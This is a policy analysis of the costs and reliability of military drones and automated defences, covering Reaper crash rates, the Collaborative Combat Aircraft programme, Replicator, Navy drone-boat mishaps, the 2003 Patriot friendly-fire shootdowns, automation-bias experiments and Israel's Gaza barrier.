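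Montgomery thought it unfair to call the Predator accident-prone, because a small fleet was flying more than all the F-16s combined. That explains why people heard about so many crashes, but not a high rate per hour, which already accounts for the amount of flying. His better argument was that the Predator's rate was falling faster than the F-16's had when that fighter entered service in large numbers, so the two aircraft were at a similar stage. But this compares only the speed of improvement, and a fleet that starts with a higher rate has more room to improve.

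By 2023, inexperience could no longer easily explain the accident rate of uncrewed aircraft. Air Force Times' *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024) reported that this rate was the highest since 2016 and about two and a half times the rate for crewed aircraft. Such accidents are rare, so a single year's figures can mislead, and the crewed rate was also the worst since 2020. Across the defence department, Class A accident rates generally rose between 2020 and 2024.

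Measuring accidents per flight hour also favours drones, because an aircraft that stays up all day takes off and lands less often. Norton gives about 17 hours for a basic Reaper's flight, so the four accidents of 2017 happened in roughly 17,000 flights, or one in 4,300. If crewed flights average three hours (a guess), the crewed rate for 2023 is one accident in about 28,000 flights. The hourly rate is the right one for a buyer who wants hours of surveillance, but the rate per flight may matter more to people who live near the runway.

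The cost of a crash depends on the aircraft. At 23 losses per million hours, replacing each lost Global Hawk at full price would cost $5,500 per flying hour. Assuming a round figure of $30 million per Reaper and the loss of one in every Class A mishap, Reaper losses at the 2023 rate would cost about $870 per flying hour. The crash of a crewed aircraft can also kill the crew.

The Air Force's cheaper pilots do not seem to have caused the crashes. Staff officers told Norton that the separate training course for drone pilots had produced qualified crews without the increase in safety incidents that some had feared. This evidence is second-hand, but it comes from the one part of the programme where the Air Force deliberately spent less on personnel and could observe the result.

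Crashes are a shortfall in reliability, and sometimes safety. There is less agreement about effectiveness. Hoehn and colleagues describe a dispute over close air support (attacks on enemies near friendly troops). Some analysts think soldiers trust a pilot overhead more than one watching through a camera. Others reply that most soldiers have little experience with drones, and that special forces who use them often are more comfortable with them.

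The Air Force knowingly kept flying drones that crashed more often than crewed aircraft. That makes the drones a better example than the Navy's small crews of a service tolerating worse performance, because the Navy did not expect the problems its small crews had. But the drones gave the Air Force long flights and lower risk to its aircrew, and it employed more people to operate them as the fleet grew, so saving on lifetime personnel costs is a weak explanation for why it tolerated the higher crash rate.

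### One crew, several aircraft

The most obvious way to reduce the number of operators is to have each crew control more than one aircraft. The Air Force has long been working on this. DefenceTalk's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties* describes tests over Nevada of a control station designed to let a single pilot fly four Predators at once. According to CSIS, the Air Force still required one pilot and one sensor operator for each aircraft in 2021.

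Air Force Special Operations Command has since tried again, with one crew managing several Reapers. The 919th Special Operations Wing reports an experimental flight with multiple aircraft on 6 December 2023. In what was probably the same test, one pilot and one sensor operator managed three Reapers for about 30 minutes, according to SOFX's *AFSOC Advances with Three MQ-9 Reapers Controlled by Single Crew*. That is a small part of a Reaper flight, which can last most of a day.

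The command has a five-phase plan in which a single crew first flies several Reapers and later several types of drone, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. SOFX's *SOCOM Triples MQ-9 Budget for Air-Launched Drone Swarms* (2026) reports that US Special Operations Command asked for $75.8 million for the Reaper for fiscal 2027, up from $24.9 million, and wants the aircraft to launch smaller drones. Army Recognition's *US Special Forces to modify MQ-9 Reaper to launch drone swarms* describes controls that would let one crew direct the Reaper and the drones it releases, so that they could cover more ground and keep expensive aircraft further from danger.

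These are still plans and experiments. They would give each crew more aircraft but would not necessarily reduce the number of crews. The aircraft would have to do more of the routine flying themselves, so a crew supervising three of them would be closer to using an autonomous system than a crew flying a single Reaper by stick and throttle.

The Reaper's missions also limit how many aircraft one crew can fly. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9 Reaper* (2026) lists close air support, precision strikes and watching over convoys among them, and a crew could hardly do any of these with three aircraft at once. Other parts of a flight are less busy. Norton estimates that flying to and from the target area takes about 18 percent of a 22-hour flight, and that using weapons may take one hour. If one crew handled three aircraft only while they were in transit, the Air Force would save about 12 percent of the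 control element's crew time, equivalent to two or three of the 108 people in a line.

### What would have to change

CSIS recommends three ways to reduce the number of operators. One crew could control several aircraft throughout the flight. Automatic takeoff and landing could replace the pilots and sensor operators at the airfield, as it already can for the Gray Eagle, the Army's version of the Predator. Simpler controls could let one person do the work of both pilot and sensor operator. The table applies these changes one after another to three combat lines, assuming that each crew controls three aircraft all the time.

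| Staffing | People in three lines | Reduction from today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As CSIS counts it | 324 | |
| One crew controls three aircraft | 284 | 12% |
| Aircraft also take off and land automatically | 266 | 18% |
| One operator also replaces each pilot and sensor operator | 256 | 21% |

Even this optimistic version removes only about a fifth of the people, because most of those who remain are maintainers and support staff. A 27 percent increase in patrols would cancel the reduction, and the number of patrols grew by 82 percent between 2008 and 2015, from 33 to 60. At the leanest staffing in the table, 60 patrols would have needed about 5,100 people, compared with about 3,600 for 33 patrols at full staffing.

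Headcount would therefore fall only if commanders stopped asking for more flights or the Air Force refused their requests. There is no sign of that yet. *Reaper Smoke 2026 draws dozens of total and joint force RPA crews* (O'Shea, 2026), an Air Force article about a skills competition in April, describes demand for the Reaper as increasing. The service could also retire crewed aircraft as drones take over their work, but it did not do so with the U-2 during the years CSIS studied.

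Norton looked for savings from changing who does the work. Filling 74 of the 150 airfield operator posts with civilians would save the defence department $3.9 million a year and the government as a whole $5.1 million. Using enlisted pilots for 60 percent of a squadron's pilot posts would cut the squadron's yearly crew cost of $14.2 million by $1.8 million. Neither change would reduce the number of people, and the civilians could not fire weapons because the department reserves that job for military personnel.

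Uncrewed aircraft are more likely to save on personnel in missions that involve little peacetime work. An aircraft intended mainly for a major war could spend most of its time in storage while its operators practised on simulators, perhaps as part-time reservists. It would need few mechanics and no permanent crew. Surveillance drones never had this advantage, because commanders wanted them in the air every day.

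Maintainers are the largest group to reduce. CSIS suggests using the aircraft's data to predict which parts will fail, and perhaps having robots do some routine servicing. It also raises the possibility of accepting lower safety margins where a breakdown would do little harm, such as when a cheap ground vehicle stalls during a mission. That would mean accepting a less reliable machine to employ fewer people, which is the trade the strong claim describes. CSIS expects it to remain the exception, because many of the uncrewed systems the services are developing matter as much to their missions as crewed ones do and need similar maintenance.

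## Drones designed to be lost

Since the CSIS brief appeared in 2021, the US military has begun buying attritable drones, which are cheap enough that their owner plans to lose some in use. If the price of such a drone is too high, its designers can reduce its reliability, just as they can reduce its range or speed.

### What a backup is worth

A crewed fighter has backups for its vital systems so that a single fault does not kill the pilot. The designers of a drone can leave some of them out. If money is the only concern, the most that a backup is worth is:

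value of a backup = crashes prevented per flying hour × hours flown over the aircraft's life × cost of a crash

The table applies this to a backup that prevents one crash per 100,000 flying hours. The prices and flying hours are round numbers for illustration.

| | Crewed fighter | Drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price | $100 million | $25 million |
| Hours flown over its life | 5,000 | 240 |
| Cost of a crash | $116.8 million | $25 million |
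| **Value of the backup** | **$5.8 million** | **$60,000** |

The drone flies two hours a month for ten years. The cost of the fighter's crash includes $6.8 million to train an F-16 pilot and $10 million for the pilot's life, assuming the pilot does not eject. Leaving out a $500,000 backup would make sense for the drone but not for the fighter.

The pilot has surprisingly little effect on this result. Even if the calculation left out the pilot's life and training, the backup would still be worth $5 million in the fighter. It is worth less in the drone mostly because the drone is cheaper and flies few hours. But no air force would use this calculation alone to decide whether to protect a pilot, though it can do so for an aircraft with nobody aboard.

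The same reasoning favours a shorter service life, since an engine built to last 5,000 hours is wasted on an aircraft that flies for 240. But the owner then has to buy replacements. Hoehn and colleagues point out that planners would probably also need more uncrewed aircraft than comparable crewed ones, to allow for accidents.

### From a price to a specification

In September 2010 Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told programme managers that he would set an affordability target for each new programme at its formal start. They had to treat the target as a design parameter, like speed or power, and could not compromise it without his permission. The department's 2011 plan for unmanned systems treated affordability as at least as important as schedule and technical performance.

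A manager with a fixed price has to make the design fit it. Engineers estimate what the range, speed, payload, sensors and service life will cost, and reduce one of them if the total is too high. Dyke Weatherington, the Pentagon's deputy director of unmanned warfare, said the department would cut capability from drone programmes where necessary to meet their cost targets, according to Defense Media Network's *Unmanned Systems' Future Lies in Autonomy*, written during the budget cuts of the early 2010s.

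This is a clear official statement that the department would accept a less capable machine to save money. However, the saving came from choosing a cheaper drone over a better one, not from replacing a person. The article paraphrases Weatherington, so he may have meant giving up only features that the mission didn't need.

George Galdorisi, the naval aviator who wrote the article, argued that drones would become affordable only when software took over more of the work of the people who keep them flying. Weatherington's approach could hinder this, because if a cost target covers only the purchase price, a manager can meet it by removing automation that would have reduced the number of operators needed.

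### The price of a robot wingman

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is a semi-autonomous, jet-powered drone that flies with crewed fighters. A fighter pilot might tell several CCAs to track an enemy aircraft, and their software would fly them and keep them in position. The Air Force wants them to scout ahead, fire missiles and jam radar. General Atomics makes one model, the FQ-42, and Anduril makes the other, the FQ-44. The prototypes are called the YFQ-42 and YFQ-44.

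The target price has changed several times. *Ready Player None?* (Sharp, 2025), a CSBA study that drew on interviews with more than 30 industry experts, traces the early figures. The later ones come from two Air & Space Forces Magazine articles, *New CCA Unit at Beale Won't Be 'Schoolhouse' to Teach Pilots* and *Air Force Officials Say They're Beating Cost Goal for CCA Drones*.

| Date | Price per aircraft | Basis |
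| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $20–40 million | Air Force target, a quarter to half the price of an F-35 |
| Later revision | $20–30 million | Air Force target, a quarter to a third |
| September 2024 | $10 million or less | Target for the first batch, according to industry experts |
| May 2025 | $27–30 million | Press report on the first batch |
| March 2026 | Below about $34 million | Official's statement that the price was well under a third |

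In 2023 the Air Force opposed Congress's attempt to set cost targets in law for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). Sharp writes that the Air Force is trying to keep the price down because it expects to lose some of the aircraft in battle. Officials nevertheless deny that the CCA is attritable. General Kenneth Wilsbach, who then ran Air Combat Command, placed its price between those of small attritable drones and crewed fighters. So the Air Force would be reluctant to lose a CCA, but it would send one into enemy defences ahead of a pilot.

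Price affected which designs the Air Force chose. Company sources told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Lockheed Martin's losing bid was more sophisticated and expensive than the service wanted. One industry official warned that CCAs would soon need some stealth to survive long enough to be useful. Lockheed sells stealthy aircraft and had just lost the contest, but the warning is reasonable, because a cheap aircraft that the enemy shoots down on its first flight may not be good value.

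The second batch could be cheaper still. In Defense One's *Next wave of Air Force drone wingmen could be cheaper, official says* (2025), an official expected it to be at the low end for both cost and capability. By March 2026 the Air Force was considering cheaper designs and more advanced ones. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, said the choice would depend on which gave the best return.

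An F-35 costs about $101 million on average, so on purchase price alone, a CCA at $25 million to $34 million breaks even if it is worth a quarter to a third of an F-35. Wilsbach said in July 2024 that he could not quantify how many CCAs would equal one crewed aircraft. The Air Force may have a classified estimate, but outsiders cannot tell whether a CCA is worth that much.

### Fewer flights and fewer people

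The CCA could save far more on personnel than surveillance drones did, because its software needs no practice flights and the Air Force plans to leave it on the ground for most of peacetime. Wilsbach said at the Mitchell Institute that CCAs would sit in hangars in "flyable storage" and probably fly about once a month.

The Air Force chose Beale Air Force Base in California as the preferred home for the first unit. A spokesperson said the unit would need "an order of magnitude" fewer people than a traditional fighter or drone unit. A fighter pilot would direct the drones, so they would not need their own pilots on the ground. Air Force and industry leaders say experiments show that one pilot can manage up to six drones.

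A Reaper line has 108 people for four aircraft, or 27 per aircraft. At a tenth of that ratio, the planned fleet of roughly 1,000 CCAs would need about 2,700 people instead of 27,000. At the Army sergeant's rate of $102,000 per person, the difference would be about $2.5 billion a year.

But the Air Force would never have hired those 27,000 people. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) quotes an Air Force report that describes the drones as enhancing crewed fighters rather than replacing them. If the service keeps its fighters, it will need 2,700 more people than it has now. The payroll would fall only if the service bought fewer crewed aircraft. That could still happen. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, conceded in 2024 that he could hardly see how the service could afford its planned drones, fighters and tankers together.

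The staffing estimate is also untested. Lieutenant General David Harris, a senior Air Force planner, said in 2024 that the service still had to think through the manpower the drones would need. In a war they would fly much more than once a month, and people would have to fuel, arm and repair them.

The purchase price leaves these costs out. In *CCA Sticker Shock*, Sharp (2025) estimates that even with a $9 million CCA, the programme would cost $35 billion to $55 billion by 2045, including development, personnel and support. Buying 1,000 of the aircraft would account for only $9 billion of that. With a $37 million version, the total would be $80 billion to $125 billion. These estimates are rough because they rest partly on a survey of experts' expectations, but officials who judge the programme by the price of each aircraft are leaving out most of its cost.

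### Tests and one crash

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from General Atomics' airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. This appears to be the only CCA crash made public by early December 2026.

General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, the point at which it balances. The company's president said in Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* that the autopilot was a new, high-performance design made for this prototype. The autopilot handles the basics of flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*. It is separate from the mission software that carries out a pilot's instructions,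 so the crash provides little evidence about whether that software works.

There is also no sign that a missing backup caused the crash. A second computer running the same software would probably have made the same mistake. If cost and speed contributed, it is more likely because the company was flying a new autopilot on a fast schedule.

General Atomics changed the software and resumed flights after about six weeks. Its president said that people learn more from setbacks than from successes. Helfrich said in Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* that the response to the crash "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". He reasons that a crash over the desert destroys one aircraft, whereas a fault that testers miss could destroy many in a war. That is a good argument for taking risks in testing, provided the tests find the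 serious faults before the Air Force buys the aircraft in large numbers.

The Air Force awarded production contracts to both companies in June 2026, four months early and less than a month after the YFQ-42A resumed flying. It plans to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. In July, GAO warned that some rapid defence programmes had been delayed because they started with immature technology. GAO was describing defence programmes in general, and the CCA has so far stayed ahead of schedule.

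The tests since then have gone well. In July a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a simulated aircraft, and Air Force Materiel Command stressed that humans kept oversight of the weapon's release. By late September, Air Force crews were flying their first FQ-44A independently (Militarnyi, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Begins Independent Operations of FQ-44A Fury Unmanned Fighter*). An F-22 pilot then directed an FQ-44 in flight (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). On 1 December, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reported that the YFQ-42A had fired a missile from an internal weapons bay, also at a simulated target.

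These tests show that the drones can take directions and launch a missile, but because the target was simulated, they don't show how well the drones would do against a real enemy that jams their radios and shoots back.

The plan to fly CCAs rarely in peacetime saves on mechanics but makes it hard to measure how reliable the aircraft are. If 150 CCAs each made one two-hour flight a month, they would fly 3,600 hours a year. At that rate, they would take about 80 years to match the 292,000 hours that Reapers flew in fiscal 2017.

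### Replicator's missing thousands

In August 2023, the Pentagon announced its Replicator programme, which aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous machines within two years. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported that the purpose was to keep pace with China. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, wanted systems that were "small, smart, cheap, and many".

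The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Replicator had delivered hundreds of systems by its August deadline, short of the thousands planned. The newspaper also reported that some of the systems were unreliable and others were too expensive or too slow to make in quantity. The Pentagon moved the work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

Planning to lose machines only makes sense if the owner can replace them quickly. Replicator's buyers were supposed to get enough cheap machines to make up for the weakness of each one, but they did not have that many by the deadline.

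### Drone boats off California

The press reported at least three failures in the Navy's 2025 trials of small autonomous boats. According to the Wall Street Journal, more than a dozen boats running Anduril's software stopped during a test in May and sat idle. Sailors later warned that the problems could lead to deaths. Anduril said such failures were a normal part of developing weapons.

Reuters reported the other two in August 2025. In one test, a support boat was towing a drone boat made by BlackSea Technologies when the drone boat suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water, but rescuers pulled the captain out. Some weeks later, in July, a drone boat stalled during another test. While officials were trying to fix the software, a second drone boat hit its side, shot over the deck and landed back in the water. BlackSea made one of the two boats, and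 its rival Saronic made the other.

Reuters' source blamed both incidents on a mixture of software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from other companies. The Navy, BlackSea and Saronic declined to comment. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

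Stopping is often the safest thing a faulty machine can do, but it is less safe among other vessels. The boats that stopped in May obstructed anyone sailing nearby, and in July one drone boat hit another that had stalled. A crewed boat in the same place would have been in the same danger.

### The reasons officials give

Personnel costs appear most clearly in the case for the CCA. Wilsbach said that storing the drones would save "a tremendous amount of money and sustainment and manpower", but he wanted to spend the savings on more aircraft. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, officials justify the purchase by the need for large numbers and fast delivery, and do not mention personnel savings. GovConWire's *Why the Air Force Wants $1B in FY27 for This UAS Program* reports that the Air Force chose the two makers partly because they could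 meet demanding production rates.

The Air Force would have a strong reason to want a cheaper aircraft even if pilots cost nothing. A CCA costs $34 million, which is $67 million less than an F-35. By the earlier rough figures, an F-16 pilot's post costs about $930,000 a year ($680,000 of it for training), or nearly $19 million over twenty years. That is a substantial sum, and it comes out of the Air Force's own budget, but it is less than a third of the difference in purchase price.

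Officials may understate the savings on pilots because pilots run the Air Force. CSIS's *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* describes the Air Force's leadership culture in past decades as pilot-centric. During the Vietnam War era, the head of Tactical Air Command reportedly said he would reconsider a reconnaissance drone when headquarters sent him eighteen-inch pilots. A general who wants today's Air Force to accept the CCA has good reason to call it a helper for pilots, however much it might save on their pay.

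Hicks said the reasons for Replicator were competition with China and the slow pace of military innovation. The Navy also wanted large numbers of drone boats, to help stop a Chinese crossing of the Taiwan Strait. Personnel costs were not prominent in the public case for either, though using boats without crews reduces the need for sailors.

### Losses that fall on other people

The case for attritable drones, which are cheap enough to lose, applies only to losses that the owner bears. When one crashes in an empty desert, its owner loses the drone and perhaps the mission. If it hits a friendly vessel or a bystander, most of the loss falls on other people.

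The owner can lose more than the price of the drone. Hoehn and colleagues note that an enemy may recover secret technology from the wreck, and that the United States has sometimes bombed its own crashed drones to prevent this. But losing a drone can lead to less harm to others than losing a crewed aircraft would. When Iran shot down a U.S. Navy surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump reportedly considered retaliatory strikes but decided against them.

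An autopilot error destroyed a YFQ-42A beside a desert airport, but the same error after take-off from a busy base could have killed someone. A service that tolerates faults because they have so far destroyed only machines may therefore also be tolerating a danger to people.

There is little evidence that this has happened with aircraft. The Air Force and General Atomics stopped flying the YFQ-42A for six weeks after a crash that hurt nobody, and the Air Force has kept humans in charge of releasing weapons. The drone boats are more concerning. After the May test, sailors warned of a danger to life, but trials continued, and two more incidents followed within about two months. The later boats may have used different software, and trials are meant to find faults, but a crewed support boat had already capsized before the July collision led officials to pause a contract.

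The risk of neglecting other people's safety is greatest with the cheapest machines. The Army plans to pay about $2,900 each for its small drones. If a life is valued at $10 million, one accidental death is as large a loss as about 3,400 drones. A backup system that prevents one crash in 1,000 flights saves the owner only $2.90 per flight, so hardly any backup is worth fitting just to save the drone. But if one crash in 100 would kill somebody, the same backup also prevents $100 of expected harm to other people per flight.

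## Automated defences watched by fewer or less-trained people

An automated weapon can become less safe while its hardware and software stay exactly the same, if its owner saves on the people who watch it. The harm depends on the machine's errors and on how many of them its operators catch:

harmful errors = errors the machine makes × share that the operators miss

Suppose a missile-defence computer labels ten friendly aircraft as threats in a year. A practised crew that misses 20 percent of such errors lets two through, while a crew that misses 60 percent lets six through. A service can end up with the weaker crew by putting fewer people at the screens, which tires them as it tired sailors on the Navy's small-crew ships, or by giving the same number of people less training and experience, as the US Army did with its Patriot missile batteries.

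### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an automated system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and shoots them down. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator agrees, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for over 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Safeguard was a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was far less for the computer to misidentify. Hawley writes that the Army at first told Patriot crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle each step of an interception.

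During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews had to stop ballistic missiles. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

#### The Tornado

Early on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the aircraft's flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile as the pilot began to descend. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of missile in use worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq.

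The crew's radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Patriot sent the aircraft an identification signal and got no reply. The Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display, and the battery had not loaded the codes for the simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used. The crew fired, and the missile killed the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams.

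The British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. The inquiry had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, so its figure is probably better, though the two figures may be measured from different moments. Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it when its path changed. But the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

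The crew also had little outside information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a radio link to a neighbouring battery. When the ministry lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, it means this isolation, not a machine acting without people.

#### The Hornet

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire automatically without a further step. On 2 April a Patriot computer reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.

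The interceptor had its own seeker. According to Hawley, it searched for the ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet instead, and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. If so, nobody chose to shoot at an aircraft. After the order, the crews had only the interceptor's flight time to stop it.

The official account differs slightly. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports the military's finding that two batteries mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers violated launch procedures. The published summary did not explain the mistake. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director, which Hawley thought unfair because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

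### How well Patriot did its job

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, clearly succeeding against eight and probably against the ninth. But two of the 11 engagements by US units, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft.

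That percentage is so high partly because there were so few enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down an aircraft in roughly one of every 20,500. When friendly sorties outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even a very low error rate produces a large share of wrong shots. It is hard to see how people could have stopped the nine missiles by hand. The automatic mode outperformed people at intercepting missiles but fell short at telling missiles from aircraft, which the Army still relied on its crews to do.

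The board identified three weaknesses. The encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the air-defence systems did not share information. Better training would have done little to fix either problem. The third weakness was that Patriot operated largely automatically, with operators trained to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky with many friendly aircraft.

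*Machine Failing* (2024) offers another explanation, arguing that military accidents of this kind are more likely when developers hear from operators only in final testing, too late to change the basic design. Hawley makes the same complaint about Patriot, so the two explanations are compatible. A poorly trained crew catches fewer of the extra errors that a poor design causes.

A crew can make the same mistake when people have more control. In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy jet that its crew had mistaken for a missile. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that an officer gave no order to stop for almost five minutes.

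### Shorter training for a more complex job

Hawley argues that success in 1991 made the Army complacent. The Army then staffed Patriot crews with less experienced people and trained them less. In *Myths of Automation, Part 2* (2014), Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw paraphrase an officer as saying that the Army had thought automation did not need well-trained crews, and had apparently been wrong. They add that units usually gave these jobs to their newest people and soon moved them to other jobs.

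The officer's reasoning overlooks what is left for people to do when automation handles most of the work. The crew must notice when the computer is wrong, which requires knowing how it classifies targets and what else could explain the symbol on the screen. Hawley had warned about this in a 1992 paper, which the Army published only after the shootdowns, in *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). An investigator told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

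*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) compared how long people prepared before taking full responsibility for similar work.

| Job | Minimum preparation |
| --- | --- |
| US Patriot control officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot control assistant (enlisted) | About 9 months |
| US en route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months |
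| Israeli Patriot control officer | 31 months |

The US times include as little as four months of learning on the job. The Israeli figure includes time in a unit, when trainees do some useful work, so comparing the totals overstates the difference in formal teaching. Even so, Israeli officers spent almost four times as long learning to run the same weapon. The study did not compare error rates, so it is not evidence that they made fewer mistakes.

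After 2003, the US Army added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent to each engagement, according to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Instructors also began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. But during a 2006 trial of new Patriot software, crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft far too often, and in 2017 Hawley wrote that training had not become substantially longer.

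### Whether the Army was trying to save money

There is some indirect evidence of a cost motive in the Patriot case. Hawley reported in 2007 that Patriot's developers assumed automation would reduce training needs. Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw call "automation" a code word for fewer people and fewer experts, both of which seem to cost less. Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues, in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (2018), say the same beliefs influenced some purchasing programmes. These are researchers' judgements about how the buyers thought. None of these publications cites a budget document in which the Army calculated the savings from training Patriot crews less, and none mentions pensions or veterans' benefits.

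The record also supports other motives. The Army used the automatic mode because ballistic missiles left too little time for anything else. It rotated crews because its personnel system moves everybody around. It also chose to focus training mainly on ballistic missiles. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that blamed twelve years of this training, during which officers lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft.

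Longer training would have been expensive. Training a US control officer for 31 months, as Israel does, would add 23 months. At the Army sergeant's rate of $102,000 a year, that is about $196,000 per person, before counting instructors, and officers cost more. If each of the three deaths is valued at $10 million, the total of $30 million would have covered the extra training for about 150 people, or nearly four for each of the 40 US fire units in the war. But the Army would have to pay for the training again whenever crews moved on, and wars are infrequent.

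The Army also bore little of the loss, since one aircraft belonged to the Royal Air Force and the other to the US Navy. It could therefore have undertrained its crews even if it had no plan to save on lifetime personnel costs.

Later problems have more to do with demand. Defence officials told senators in the mid-2010s that Patriot crews needed more training but that operations and a lack of resources got in the way, according to Defense Daily's *Concerns Over Patriot, THAAD, Training Come Down To Resources, SASC Panel Told*. The War Zone's *Overworked U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter* quotes a general who said that one of the Army's 15 battalions had been in the Middle East for close to 500 days. Small Wars Journal reports that the Army has also decided to merge the jobs of fire-control operator and launcher operator. Each soldier will have to learn both, which could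 leave less time to practise judging what the radar shows.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

Laboratory experiments support Hawley's view that supervising automation is hard, even for attentive people. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers in a simple flight simulation simultaneously keep a marker on target, manage fuel, and watch an automated system that was supposed to detect and fix engine faults. The automation's reliability stayed at either 87.5 or about 56 percent for some volunteers and switched between those levels every ten minutes for others.

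Volunteers caught about a third of the faults that the automation missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability varied. In a second experiment, people whose only task was to watch the automation caught nearly all of its failures. Having other work was therefore part of the problem. This matters to a service that cuts a crew and gives the remaining people several jobs each.

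By the formula above, these results imply that fewer faults go unnoticed with the less reliable automation. Automation with a constant reliability of 87.5 percent misses 12.5 percent of faults, and if people catch a third of those, about 8 percent of all faults go unnoticed. The automation whose reliability changed averaged 72 percent, so it missed 28 percent of faults, but people caught most of those, leaving about 5 percent of all faults unnoticed. This is a rough calculation from group averages, and it would not hold for a machine that almost never fails.

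In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students flew a simulated aircraft with accurate gauges, and half of them also had a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. The computer failed to prompt them about six events that the gauges showed to both groups. Students without the computer responded to 97 percent of these events, and those with it responded to 59 percent. Many of those with the computer also followed its advice when the gauges showed it was wrong.

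The volunteers in these experiments were not trained missile crews, and the automation failed several times in a session. A Patriot crew may go months without seeing an error, which probably makes errors harder to notice, but the crew also knows that lives depend on catching one. Hawley and colleagues conclude from similar studies that operators should learn the situations in which their machine is unreliable. They also cite research in which automation that was less than 75 percent reliable was worse than none.

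In an experiment published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify simulated aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and greater knowledge reduced this tendency. The participants were members of the public, but the result suggests that a short introductory course could be worse than no course or a thorough one. In the Journal of Advanced Military Studies (2025), Lieutenant Commander Jonathan Alexander considers how operators may become "enmeshed" in teams of people and machines, with new moral risks. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis air-defence system and concludes that organisations can use the same technology very differently.

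### Israel's Gaza barrier

Israel completed a new barrier about 65 kilometres long around the Gaza Strip in December 2021, at a cost of about $1.1 billion. It combined an underground wall to block tunnels with a six-metre-high steel fence, radar, cameras and machine guns on towers. Automated sensors warned of movement, but soldiers in control rooms watched the screens and fired the guns by remote control.

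Israeli officials later acknowledged that the army had moved soldiers away from the fence partly because it believed the barrier could do much of their work.

On 7 October 2023, Hamas disabled the system before most of its fighters crossed. Rockets drove soldiers into shelters. Small drones dropped explosives on towers that carried communications equipment, cameras and guns, and snipers shot out other cameras. Fighters then broke through the fence in dozens of places with explosives and bulldozers. They overran the Nahal Oz base, where many of the observers worked, and attacked the headquarters responsible for the area. The attackers killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took 251 hostages.

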